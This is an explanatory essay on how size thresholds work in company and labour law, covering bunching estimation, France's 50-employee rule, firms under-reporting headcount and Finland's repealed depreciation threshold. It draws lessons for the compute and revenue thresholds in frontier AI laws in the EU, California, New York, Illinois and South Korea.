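# Size thresholds in financial and company law, and what they teach about thresholds for frontier AI

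## Size thresholds and the AI laws that use them

A size threshold is a value of some measure of size, above which a legal duty applies. Tax offices, labour ministries, bank supervisors and merger authorities use them. A shop must register for value-added tax once its sales pass a set figure, a bank faces stricter supervision once its total assets pass one, and merging companies must notify the authorities only if they are big enough. Economists have studied these thresholds for decades because firms respond to them, sometimes by deliberately staying below them.

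Since 2023, lawmakers have begun to apply similar thresholds to artificial intelligence. The European Union, South Korea and three American states now place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and the three states add a second threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. These laws target what the industry calls frontier models, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines as models at least as capable as the best that exist when they appear. Because that standard changes every few months, lawmakers used numerical thresholds instead.

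### Why laws spare small firms

Much of the cost of complying with a rule depends little on a firm's size. Every firm has to read the law, write the policy, hire the auditor and file the report, and a firm of twenty people needs nearly as many hours for this as a firm of two thousand. Illinois will soon require the largest AI developers to pay for an independent audit every year. If an audit cost a hypothetical $1 million, it would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a developer with $500 million in revenue and 20 percent from a start-up with $5 million. A uniform rule therefore burdens the smallest firms most, and it may keep some from starting at all, which benefits existing firms.

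A regulator with a handful of technical staff can examine ten developers properly but not three hundred. Exempting smaller developers can also determine who pays for the regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers alone will cover the cost of running the state's AI regime, in proportional shares.

Another argument for size thresholds is that big firms do more harm. This is often true, since a canning plant can poison more people than a food stall, but it fails in some fields. A model that can help design a pathogen is about as dangerous at a ten-person company as at a giant one. In the findings of SB 53, their 2025 law on frontier AI (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that models from such companies may one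 day pose a significant catastrophic risk, in which case the state may need another law. If the possible harm is large enough, missing one dangerous firm or model below the threshold can outweigh the savings from exempting every harmless firm.

### A threshold, its trigger measure and its notch

Suppose a law requires every firm with 50 or more employees to run a works council, a body through which staff negotiate with management, and that running one costs €40,000 a year. The trigger measure is the quantity on which lawmakers set the threshold. Here it is the number of employees, and the threshold is 50.

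Suppose a firm has 49 employees, and each further worker would add €5,000 a year to profit. Hiring the fiftieth also triggers a cost of €40,000, so the firm ends up €35,000 worse off. This jump in total cost is called a notch. The firm would make less profit with 50 to 56 employees than with 49, and would only match its original profit at 57. An owner who would otherwise have settled at 53 will probably stop at 49. If enough owners do the same, an unusual number of firms will have just under 50 employees, a pattern economists call bunching.

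### Counting training compute

The AI laws also needed a measure to trigger their rules, and most use training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A developer can calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds.

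A developer might train a model for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation might be 35 percent, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for each other.

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within its first week and the American and Korean threshold of 10^26 after about 66 days. But at 25 percent utilisation, the same chips would perform only 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP over the same ninety days, just under 10^26. Only the developer knows its utilisation well, so an outsider who estimates compute from the size of a data centre can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

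Drafters should also get the unit right. Training compute is a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Legal commentary regularly confuses the two. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* both describe the thresholds in operations per second. A statute that made this mistake would regulate the speed of a computer instead of the model.

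California's definition includes the operations used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would cross the threshold alone.

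### The AI triggers as of December 2026

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties fall on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies mainly by having high-impact capabilities, a criterion Rijo traces to the same idea of matching the most advanced models. Training above 10^25 FLOP creates a legal presumption that a model has such capabilities. The European Commission can also decide to put a smaller model into the category. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Rijo reports, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text, pictures or video. The 50,000-chip cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about an hour and a half. CSIS lists technical documentation and a copyright policy as two basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market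 access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked. CSIS finds that it remains the reference point for most state bills. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. The compute that the developer intends to use counts, so the duties can apply before training is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

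Summaries of SB 53 tend to conflate its compute and revenue thresholds. CSIS writes that the law covers only models whose developers reach the revenue threshold, but the statute's text contradicts this. A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are light. The transparency report has seven items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and most product pages already include the bulk of them. The expensive duties apply only to developers that meet both thresholds. A start-up therefore faces a small notch at 10^26 operations and a larger one later, when its revenue passes $500 million, whereas a company already above that revenue takes on all the duties with its first frontier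 model.

New York eventually adopted the same design. The legislature first defined a large developer by compute, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the bill's breadth, and the 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act's fines for failing to file required reports apply only to large frontier developers, so a small developer above 10^26 operations has duties under the act but faces little penalty for ignoring them.

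Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as close copies of those in the other two laws, with a compulsory independent audit as the main addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Sources differ on the deadline for reporting an ordinary incident. CSIS puts it at 15 days, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that one chamber passed to the other, allows 72 hours.

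South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The science ministry set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP or more, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). ZwillGen adds that a system must meet several other criteria, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology. A model above the threshold could therefore fall outside the rule once it is no longer state of the art. Yoo (2026) reports a grace period of at least a year before the government investigates or fines anyone.

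The US federal government has no size threshold for frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the government may see "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Whether a model is covered depends on its result on a classified test of cyber ability, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, but it cannot work out the answer itself, as it could with a published numerical threshold. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, attributed the secrecy to officials wanting to hide that they would fail to agree on anything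 better than 10^26 FLOP. In Congress, a bipartisan House draft bill would put duties on large developers and bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

| Rule | Trigger | Duties that follow | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Enforceable since August 2026 | *Article 51*; CSIS; Stan |
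| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 | AGORA |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | Above 10^26 FLOP and above $500 million revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 | AGORA |
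| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | From January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines as California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Latham & Watkins |
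| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other criteria | Run a risk management plan, protect users over the system's life, report to the government | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least a year | Cooley; ZwillGen; Yoo |
| US executive order | No size trigger; classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary early access for the government | Signed June 2026 | Ropes & Gray; Washington Examiner |

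It is unclear how many models each threshold covers. Rijo cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates compute from public information, of 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. CSIS, also relying on Epoch AI, gives about eighteen for May 2026, of which three are above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The number of models above a fixed threshold should not fall over a year, so the two counts must be based on different selections of models. Developers also seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. CSIS infers that the American threshold covers only xAI and OpenAI in practice, which is probably too few developers.

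### Capability thresholds

The large AI companies also set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as giving real help with building a weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer first identifies a danger and describes the level of ability that would make it serious. It then tests the model and adds protections if the model has reached that level or come close. These may be tighter security around the model or stricter limits on what it will answer.

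Rijo describes the main versions. Anthropic's policy ranks models by AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities against two levels, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind has five "Critical Capability Levels". When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the reasoning version as High in biology, and the amount of compute behind the model did not affect that label.

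Size and ability have different weaknesses as triggers for legal duties. A developer can forecast a model's training compute before buying the chips, so it knows early which duties will apply. It can learn the model's abilities only by testing it once it is at least partly trained, and weak tests will miss some of them. But a large model with weak abilities can cross a compute threshold for no good reason, and a small, well-made one can be dangerous far below it. Legislators chose the threshold of 10^26 operations, while each company writes its own capability thresholds and judges its own results, unless outsiders do some of the testing.

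SB 53 combines size thresholds with capability thresholds. It uses compute and revenue to determine which companies are large frontier developers. Each of these companies sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must describe in its published framework how it defines and assesses them.

### What a drafter has to settle

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. For anyone drafting or judging a threshold, that choice breaks down into smaller ones:

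1. How would anyone find out whether firms are holding themselves below the line?
2. What should the threshold measure: compute, revenue, spending, users, tested ability, or some mix?
3. Where should the line go, and which duties should start there? The works council shows how much depends on the second half of that question.
4. How could a firm get under the line without becoming any smaller or safer, and which rules would stop it?
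5. What happens to a dangerous firm or model that is honestly below it?
6. When should a regulator be able to name a firm or model by judgment, whatever its size?
7. Who may change the number, how often, and on what evidence?
8. How can a drafter test the threshold before it becomes law, and check afterwards that it works?

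## How to tell whether firms are staying below a threshold

A firm with 49 employees may be staying below a threshold of 50 or may simply need 49 people, and owners seldom say which. Economists therefore look across thousands of firms for bunching, meaning an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold. Tax researchers developed this method, called bunching estimation, and economists now also use it to study labour law, welfare benefits and other rules with a cut-off.

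The hard part is knowing how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. Researchers have to estimate this counterfactual distribution from firms that the rule presumably doesn't affect.

### A worked estimate

In the previous section's works council example, each extra worker adds €5,000 of profit until the firm reaches the size its owner wants. Suppose a researcher knows this figure but not the council's cost, which is €40,000 a year, and tries to estimate it from a count of firms. All the counts here are invented.

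The researcher plots the number of firms at every headcount from 40 to 60. The counts fall by ten with each extra employee, except between 46 and 56, where they rise to a peak at 49, drop sharply at 50 and return to the trend only at 57. The researcher leaves out this stretch, called the window, and fits a curve to the remaining counts. In this example they lie on a straight line, from 1,000 firms at 40 employees to 800 at 60. Real counts need a more flexible curve, usually a polynomial, as Method Atlas' teaching page *Bunching Estimation* describes. Extending the curve across the window gives the counterfactual.

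| Employees | Firms counted | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 950 | 950 | 0 |
| 46 | 1,040 | 940 | +100 |
| 47 | 1,230 | 930 | +300 |
| 48 | 1,920 | 920 | +1,000 |
| 49 | 3,050 | 910 | +2,140 |
| 50 to 56 | 2,550 | 6,090 | −3,540 |
| 57 | 830 | 830 | 0 |

Compared with the fitted curve, there are 3,540 too many firms below the threshold and 3,540 too few above it. The totals should match if firms have only moved down from above the threshold and none have closed because of the rule. Researchers often adjust the curve until the totals match.

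To estimate the rule's cost from the excess, the researcher works out which firms moved. The counterfactual has 3,540 firms with 50 to 53 employees, the same number as the excess, and owners who wanted to be only slightly over the line lose the least by staying under it. If those are the firms that moved, an owner who wanted 53 workers gave up four of them, and €20,000 of profit, to avoid the rule. An owner who wanted 54 would have had to give up €25,000 and chose not to. The rule would then cost a firm between €20,000 and €25,000 a year.

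That is about half the true figure, because 2,550 firms still have 50 to 56 employees even though all of them would earn more if they went back to 49. Some owners have never heard of the rule, some cannot shed staff quickly, and some are on their way to a larger size. These firms make up 42 percent of those that would be in that range without the rule. A researcher can treat them as unresponsive and look instead at how far above the threshold the shortage of firms extends. It extends to 56 employees, where an owner who stays at 49 gives up seven workers and €35,000. It is gone by 57, where staying at 49 would cost €40,000. The same table therefore gives a higher estimate, between €35,000 and €40,000.

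### Where the method goes wrong

The researcher has to choose where the window begins and ends, often by eye. If the researcher had ended it at 53, it would have held only 2,060 missing firms against 3,540 extra ones, and the low counts from 54 to 56 would have pulled the fitted curve down. The mismatch is obvious in invented data, but real counts are noisy and the shortage fades out gradually, so two careful researchers can choose different windows and get different cost estimates.

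Rounded figures also hide part of the gap at and just above a threshold. If a rule starts at 50 employees, an owner who isn't sure of the headcount writes 50, and the firm is counted among those the rule covers. Researchers usually correct for this by measuring the excess of firms at round numbers where no rule starts, then subtracting a similar excess at the threshold. The problem comes up often because lawmakers also like round numbers, such as $500 million in revenue.

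Slow adjustment is harder to correct for. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (2024) removes the need to choose by eye the range around the threshold where firms bunch. It also adds one parameter for the size of the steps between available choices, since a firm may have to hire a whole shift or nobody. In the paper's simulations, the conventional method could underestimate how strongly people respond and give too narrow a margin of error. The new method still needs many firms at each size, so it can do little with a dozen AI developers.

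Every version described so far assumes that the rule affects only firms near the threshold, which is why the fitted curve uses the counts at 57 and above.

### The French rule at 50 employees

The best-known case of firms staying below a threshold comes from French labour law. In the years economists have studied most, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the labour ministry detailed monthly reports on employment contracts. Collective dismissals also became more expensive.

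*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering about 2.2 million French firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and concentrates on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing, where productivity is easier to measure. Employers report their headcount on the tax return as an average of the number of staff at the end of each quarter. The number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees, and there is no such drop in American data. Firms were also more likely to stay at 49 than at nearby sizes. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 percent had the same number two years running, compared with 4 percent of firms at 47 and 2 percent at 52.

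To estimate the cost to the whole economy, which the local calculation in the worked example leaves out, the three economists extended a model that Robert Lucas published in 1978. In the model, people differ in managerial talent. The most talented run firms, and the better the manager, the more workers the firm can use. Everyone else works for a wage. Regulation costs a firm with 50 or more workers a fixed sum plus a percentage of each worker's wage, which works like a tax on labour.

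Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so a plot of the number of firms against their size is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In the French data, the line has a bulge just under 50 employees and a valley just above, then resumes at the same slope but lower down. Garicano and colleagues estimate the percentage cost from this lasting drop. In their model, a fixed cost would produce the bulge and the valley but no lasting drop, because it does not change how many workers a firm wants once the firm is large enough to pay it.

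The formula is short:

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

T is the number of firms above the gap as a share of the number expected from the lower part of the line, and τ is 1 plus the labour tax. β is the slope of the line, about 1.8. θ describes how fast output grows as a firm adds workers, and the economists took its value, 0.8, from earlier research. With these numbers the exponent is −4. About 9 percent of the expected firms are missing at each size above the gap, so T is roughly 0.91 and τ comes to 1.023, which means a labour tax of 2.3 percent.

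The result depends heavily on θ. The same data imply a tax of 0.7 percent if θ is 0.9 and 5.9 percent if it is 0.5. The estimated fixed sum is also odd because it is negative, at minus 94 percent of one worker's annual pay. The economists suggest that the reporting duties push firms to keep better staff records, which saves them money elsewhere. With the fixed sum and the tax combined, regulation costs a firm only about a fifth of an average wage, around €6,700 a year, when it hires its fiftieth worker, and another 2.3 percent of a wage for each further worker.

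### Why wages matter so much

Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, which is large for a 2.3 percent tax on part of the workforce. Most of the estimated loss comes from an assumption about wages.

If wages can fall freely, the rule makes larger firms want fewer workers, pay drops, and small firms hire more people. Small firms end up 9 percent bigger than they would be without the rule, and large firms 2.5 percent smaller. Large firms' labour costs rise by only 0.5 percent, because lower wages offset most of the burden. Nearly everyone still has a job and output falls by just 0.02 percent of GDP, but workers bear much of the cost.

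The loss in this case is still 1.3 percent of GDP, and nearly all of it is the cost of compliance, in managers' time, council budgets and paperwork. Counting that as waste assumes that employees get nothing from it. If workers valued the councils enough to accept lower pay for them, pay should drop in firms above 50 employees, and the economists find that it does not. But they also argue that the minimum wage and the unions keep French pay from falling, which would make this weak evidence that workers don't value the councils.

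If wages cannot fall far enough, small firms have no reason to hire all the workers whom larger firms turn away, and some of those workers stay unemployed. France has a high minimum wage, and collective agreements cover about 90 percent of its workers. The economists therefore assume that wages fall only 70 percent as far as they would in a flexible market. Under that assumption, about 140,000 jobs disappear and the loss grows to 3.4 percent of GDP.

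They chose 70 percent because it makes the model match the gap in structural unemployment between France (8.3 percent) and the United States (5.7 percent). That gap surely has many causes besides the 50-employee rule, so this looks like the weakest step in the calculation. Two other ways of setting the number gave 67 and 62 percent, with losses of 3.7 and 4.0 percent of GDP. If the model lets firms replace workers with machines, the main estimate falls to about 2.5 percent.

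Gourio and Roys (2012) studied the same French threshold in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* and got a very different answer. They found that the rule costs a firm a one-time sum of about one year's average salary, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04 percent. Removing it would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent, or by about a tenth of that if new firms enter easily. Garicano and colleagues object that a one-time cost cannot explain why firms that had already passed 50 in the previous five years still crowd at 49. But the two studies' estimates of lost output alone are both small and not far apart. The large French estimate depends on also counting compliance costs and unemployment.

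### Headcounts that employers declare

All of these estimates rest on the headcount that employers report on a tax form. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked that number against social-security records, which list every job in every French firm with its start date, end date and hours. They rebuilt each firm's headcount for 2002 to 2015 using the tax form's definition. In the rebuilt data, the peak at 49 disappeared and they found no jump at 50.

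Employers often miscount their workers, so understatement alone doesn't prove intent. At most sizes, about half of firms declare fewer workers than social-security records show. Near 50 workers, the share rises to about 70 percent. The strongest evidence of intent is the amount by which firms understate. Understating by exactly one worker becomes much more common when the true figure is 50, by two when it is 51, and so on, always by the amount that brings the declared number to 49. This pattern is still visible in firms more than 20 workers over the threshold. There is no similar pattern among firms that overstate. If many firms really had 49 workers and errors in the social-security files had hidden this, firms with a reconstructed count of 48 should often have declared 49, and they did not.

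An employer risks little by under-reporting its headcount on the tax form, because the figure does not normally affect the tax bill and tax inspectors have no reason to check it. The risk is greater with social-security filings. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, note that employers can be fined for each wrong or missing line, and that payroll software has had to generate the filings automatically since 2006.

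The headcount that triggers a works council differs from the one on the tax return. The labour code uses full-time equivalents, with special rules for part-timers, temporary staff and replacements, and a firm had to be above the threshold for twelve months in three years. Only the employer has the information to calculate this, so unions and employees looking for firms without a council had to rely on the published headcount, which comes from the tax return. The share of firms with a council, or at least an election for one, jumps from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount reaches 50, but does not jump when the reconstructed full-time equivalent reaches 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had not reported an election. Profit-sharing follows the same pattern.

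One dispute shows how hard it is to establish the true size of a workforce. Workers sued in 2009 for profit-sharing payments that they said their firm had owed them since 2005. The works council's auditor put the November 2004 workforce at 50.31, and the employer's auditor at 49.98. The country's highest civil court settled the dispute in the workers' favour in June 2017.

Training compute has a similar weakness, since outsiders rarely know how fully a developer used its chips. A cluster of declared training runs just under 10^26 FLOP would therefore prove little until someone compared the declared figures with records kept for another purpose, such as a cloud provider's bills.

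### What is left of the French estimate

The worked example used the excess of firms at 49 to estimate the rule's cost, on the assumption that an owner loses €5,000 in profit for each worker not hired. An owner who hires the workers but reports 49 loses none of that profit. If owners do this, the excess shows only that complying with the rule costs more than misreporting, which costs almost nothing. The firms reporting 49 may also be larger than they claim. By the social-security count, firms declaring 49 employees grew as much the following year as firms that had declared themselves over the threshold.

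Askenazy and colleagues still find that the rule costs firms money. Profit per employee falls from about €6,400 to €5,300 where declared size reaches 50, a loss of some €55,000 for a firm of that size. This is about eight times the €6,700 implied by the estimate from the size distribution, so the peak in that distribution seems to be a poor guide even to what firms pay. Askenazy and colleagues estimate that the councils and the profit-sharing payments account for around €40,000 of the loss. Much of that money goes to employees, so the cost to the country is far smaller than the cost to the owner, and value added per worker is the same on both sides of the threshold.

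They also warn against treating the owner's reluctance as a measure of the firm's costs. A manager may dislike sharing authority with a council even when it does the business no harm. Some firms also lose subsidies or exemptions when they grow past the threshold, and the peak would reflect those losses too.

The online appendix to *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* already contains a serious defence of the original estimate. It reruns the model on social-security data, using both full-time equivalents and a headcount on 31 December. The peak was weaker and the fixed part of the cost changed, but the tax on labour was "remarkably stable". The tax estimate comes from the whole line being lower above 50 employees, and that drop remains when the peak fades. A drop of 9 percent is easy to miss in the range that Askenazy and colleagues plot, from 30 to 70 employees.

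The other evidence from Garicano and colleagues is weaker. They find that investment per worker and productivity are both unusually high just below 50 workers, and argue that firms have no reason to falsify investment figures. But understating headcount is enough to raise investment per worker. A firm with 52 workers that declares 49 appears to invest 6 percent more per head. Hours per worker also rise by 3.6 percent just under the line, which fits owners asking for overtime instead of hiring and may be a real effect. Askenazy and colleagues also concede that in their rebuilt data, headcounts just below the line vary slightly less from year to year than those just above it, so a few owners probably do hold back from hiring.

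The peak is therefore mostly a reporting effect, and a drafter should not cite 3.4 percent of GDP as the cost of a size threshold. The case for a real cost depends on whether the rule lowers the line above 50 employees. That is hard to settle from French data alone, because it requires knowing that the line would have been straight without the rule.

### Firms missing far above the line

Finland is a better test because it abolished its threshold and left records from before and after. From 1973 to 2009, firms there paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their annual capital depreciation was above a set amount (€50,500 in the final years). Depreciation is the value that equipment and buildings lose in a year, so the higher rate depended roughly on how much capital a firm owned. Firms with little capital relative to their wage bill were exempt from the higher rate.

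Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, followed all Finnish firms from 1996 to 2016. While the depreciation threshold was in force, there were about 18 percent fewer firms above it than there would otherwise have been. The shortage extended to firms with over €400,000 of depreciation, more than eight times the threshold.

They explain this by showing how small delays add up. A firm that decides not to cross this year starts next year from a smaller base, and some firms that would have grown to twice or five times the threshold size never do. In the simplest version of their model, firms are either small or large. Suppose, with invented rates, that 2 percent of small firms become large each year and 8 percent of large firms become small. The share of large firms settles at 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. If a threshold deters 18 percent of the firms that would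 have crossed, the crossing rate drops to 1.64 percent and the share of large firms settles at 1.64/(1.64 + 8), or 17 percent. The threshold therefore reduces the number of large firms by 15 percent, although it affects only small firms' decisions.

Jysmä and colleagues measured that deterrence by comparing the growth rates of firms just under the threshold with those of smaller firms. They estimated how many firms stayed below the threshold when their growth should have carried them over it. The estimate was 18 percent, and it rose to 20 and 26 percent when they used still smaller firms for comparison. They then used only data from 2005 to 2007 to predict the distribution of firms without the threshold. The actual distribution in 2011 to 2013, after the repeal, closely matched the prediction, a check that the French studies lacked.

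The 2009 recession fell between the years compared, but a recession is unlikely to fill the gap in firm sizes above one old tax threshold. False accounting doesn't seem to explain the result either, because auditors examine almost all these firms' accounts, and the depreciation in them follows the same pattern as the figure declared for tax. The economists also found little sign that firms had split up or rented equipment to stay below the threshold.

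The threshold had also made the affected firms about 10 percent smaller in employment, capital and value added. The usual before-and-after comparison of firms above and below the line misses almost all of this effect. Some firms stay below the line because of the threshold and cross it after the repeal. They are still small when they cross, so they lower the average above the line and hide the growth that the repeal caused.

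If the rule reduces the number of firms at every size above the threshold, the ordinary bunching calculation will undercount the missing firms when the researcher fits the curve to those sizes, because the estimate of how many firms there would be without the rule will be too low. Data from before the rule began or after it ended help more than a more sophisticated curve.

Garicano and colleagues treat a lasting drop in the number of French firms above the threshold as proof of a per-worker cost, because a fixed cost cannot cause one in their model. In the Finnish model it can, because a fixed cost deters some firms from crossing the threshold each year, which leaves fewer firms at larger sizes too. The estimated 2.3 percent tax might therefore be too high, in which case large French firms pay less for the rule than the estimate implies and more of the harm comes from firms that never grew.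 Applying the Finnish method to the rebuilt French headcounts would test this.

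## Choosing what the threshold measures

French employers could declare 49 workers while employing more because the figure came from a form that nobody had a reason to check. A drafter can avoid some of this trouble by choosing a trigger measure that meets four conditions. It rises and falls with the risk that the law addresses. The firm and the regulator know its value early enough to act before any harm occurs. An outsider can verify it. And a firm cannot lower it without giving up something it wants.

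*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, advises lawmakers to start with what a law is for, because how well a measure tracks the risk depends on which risk the law addresses. It suggests headcount or revenue for a law meant to avoid burdening start-ups, and test results for one meant to prevent misuse. The number of users suits a law concerned with failures of a product that many people depend on.

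The frontier AI laws are mostly about catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. This table scores six candidate measures with that kind of risk in mind.

| Measure | Tracks the risk | Known before the harm | Outsider can verify | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, before training starts | Yes, if the developer rents its chips | Mostly |
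| Training cost | Loosely | Yes, as a budget | Partly | No |
| Company revenue | Poorly | Not always, since sales come after training | Yes, from audited accounts | Yes |
| Research spending | Loosely | Yes, as a budget | Partly | Partly |
| Number of users | Well for accidents, poorly for theft or attacks | No, only after release | Partly | Yes |
| Measured capability | Best of the six | Only after some training | Only with access to the model | No |

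### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for compute, and their ranking of possible measures is close to the table's on compute, users and capability. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, linked to it only through several steps. More training compute gives a model a lower loss, meaning it makes smaller errors when predicting text, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Each of these links is imperfect. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss improves smoothly, and the danger also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society defends itself.

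Training compute does much better on the other criteria. Because the developer knows the total in advance, a regulator can require tight security during training. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could lower its score on a published test without making the model less capable.

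Verification is harder when there is no cloud provider to ask, as with Google, which trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may need a way to monitor a developer's computing resources. They also warn against letting companies decide whether a rule covers them, which led to widespread "null compliance" under earlier New York AI policy.

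Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter. Developers would notify the government of models above the threshold and test them, and the test results, rather than compute, would determine the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute the same role and warns against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Without a filter, every model would have to be tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 reply to critics, says this would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no danger, at a cost many start-ups could not afford.

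### Where the link weakens

In the best-known criticism, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) describes the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thinks that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale.

Heim and Koessler reply that a filter does not need such predictions. It only has to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that almost certainly are not. This is a good answer for models above the threshold, because the developer of a harmless one only does some unnecessary testing and reporting. For a duty as light as registration, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the downside as some extra paperwork for some companies. The answer is much weaker for models below the threshold, because nobody has to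 examine them. The dispute therefore depends on how often a developer can build something dangerous with less compute than the threshold, which has been getting easier to do.

Reinforcement learning may make training compute a less reliable measure of what a model can do. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the later stages usually added around 1 percent. OpenAI's o1, released that September, relied heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total. The paper argues that a training-compute threshold will miss gains from reinforcement learning, but it defines training compute as what the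 developer uses before that stage. California's law counts the compute used in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. This fixes the omission, but if reinforcement learning yields more ability per operation, two models with the same total can still differ a lot in what they can do.

A bigger gap is that training compute excludes inference, the compute used each time a model runs. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time to work on an answer, so a developer can make up for a smaller training run with more inference. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also finds that none of the European, American or British compute thresholds count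 inference.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points to plateaus beyond which extra inference stops helping, so a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times more of it without a lot of further research. Adding inference to the total that the law counts would not work well, because the amount depends on what the user is doing. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

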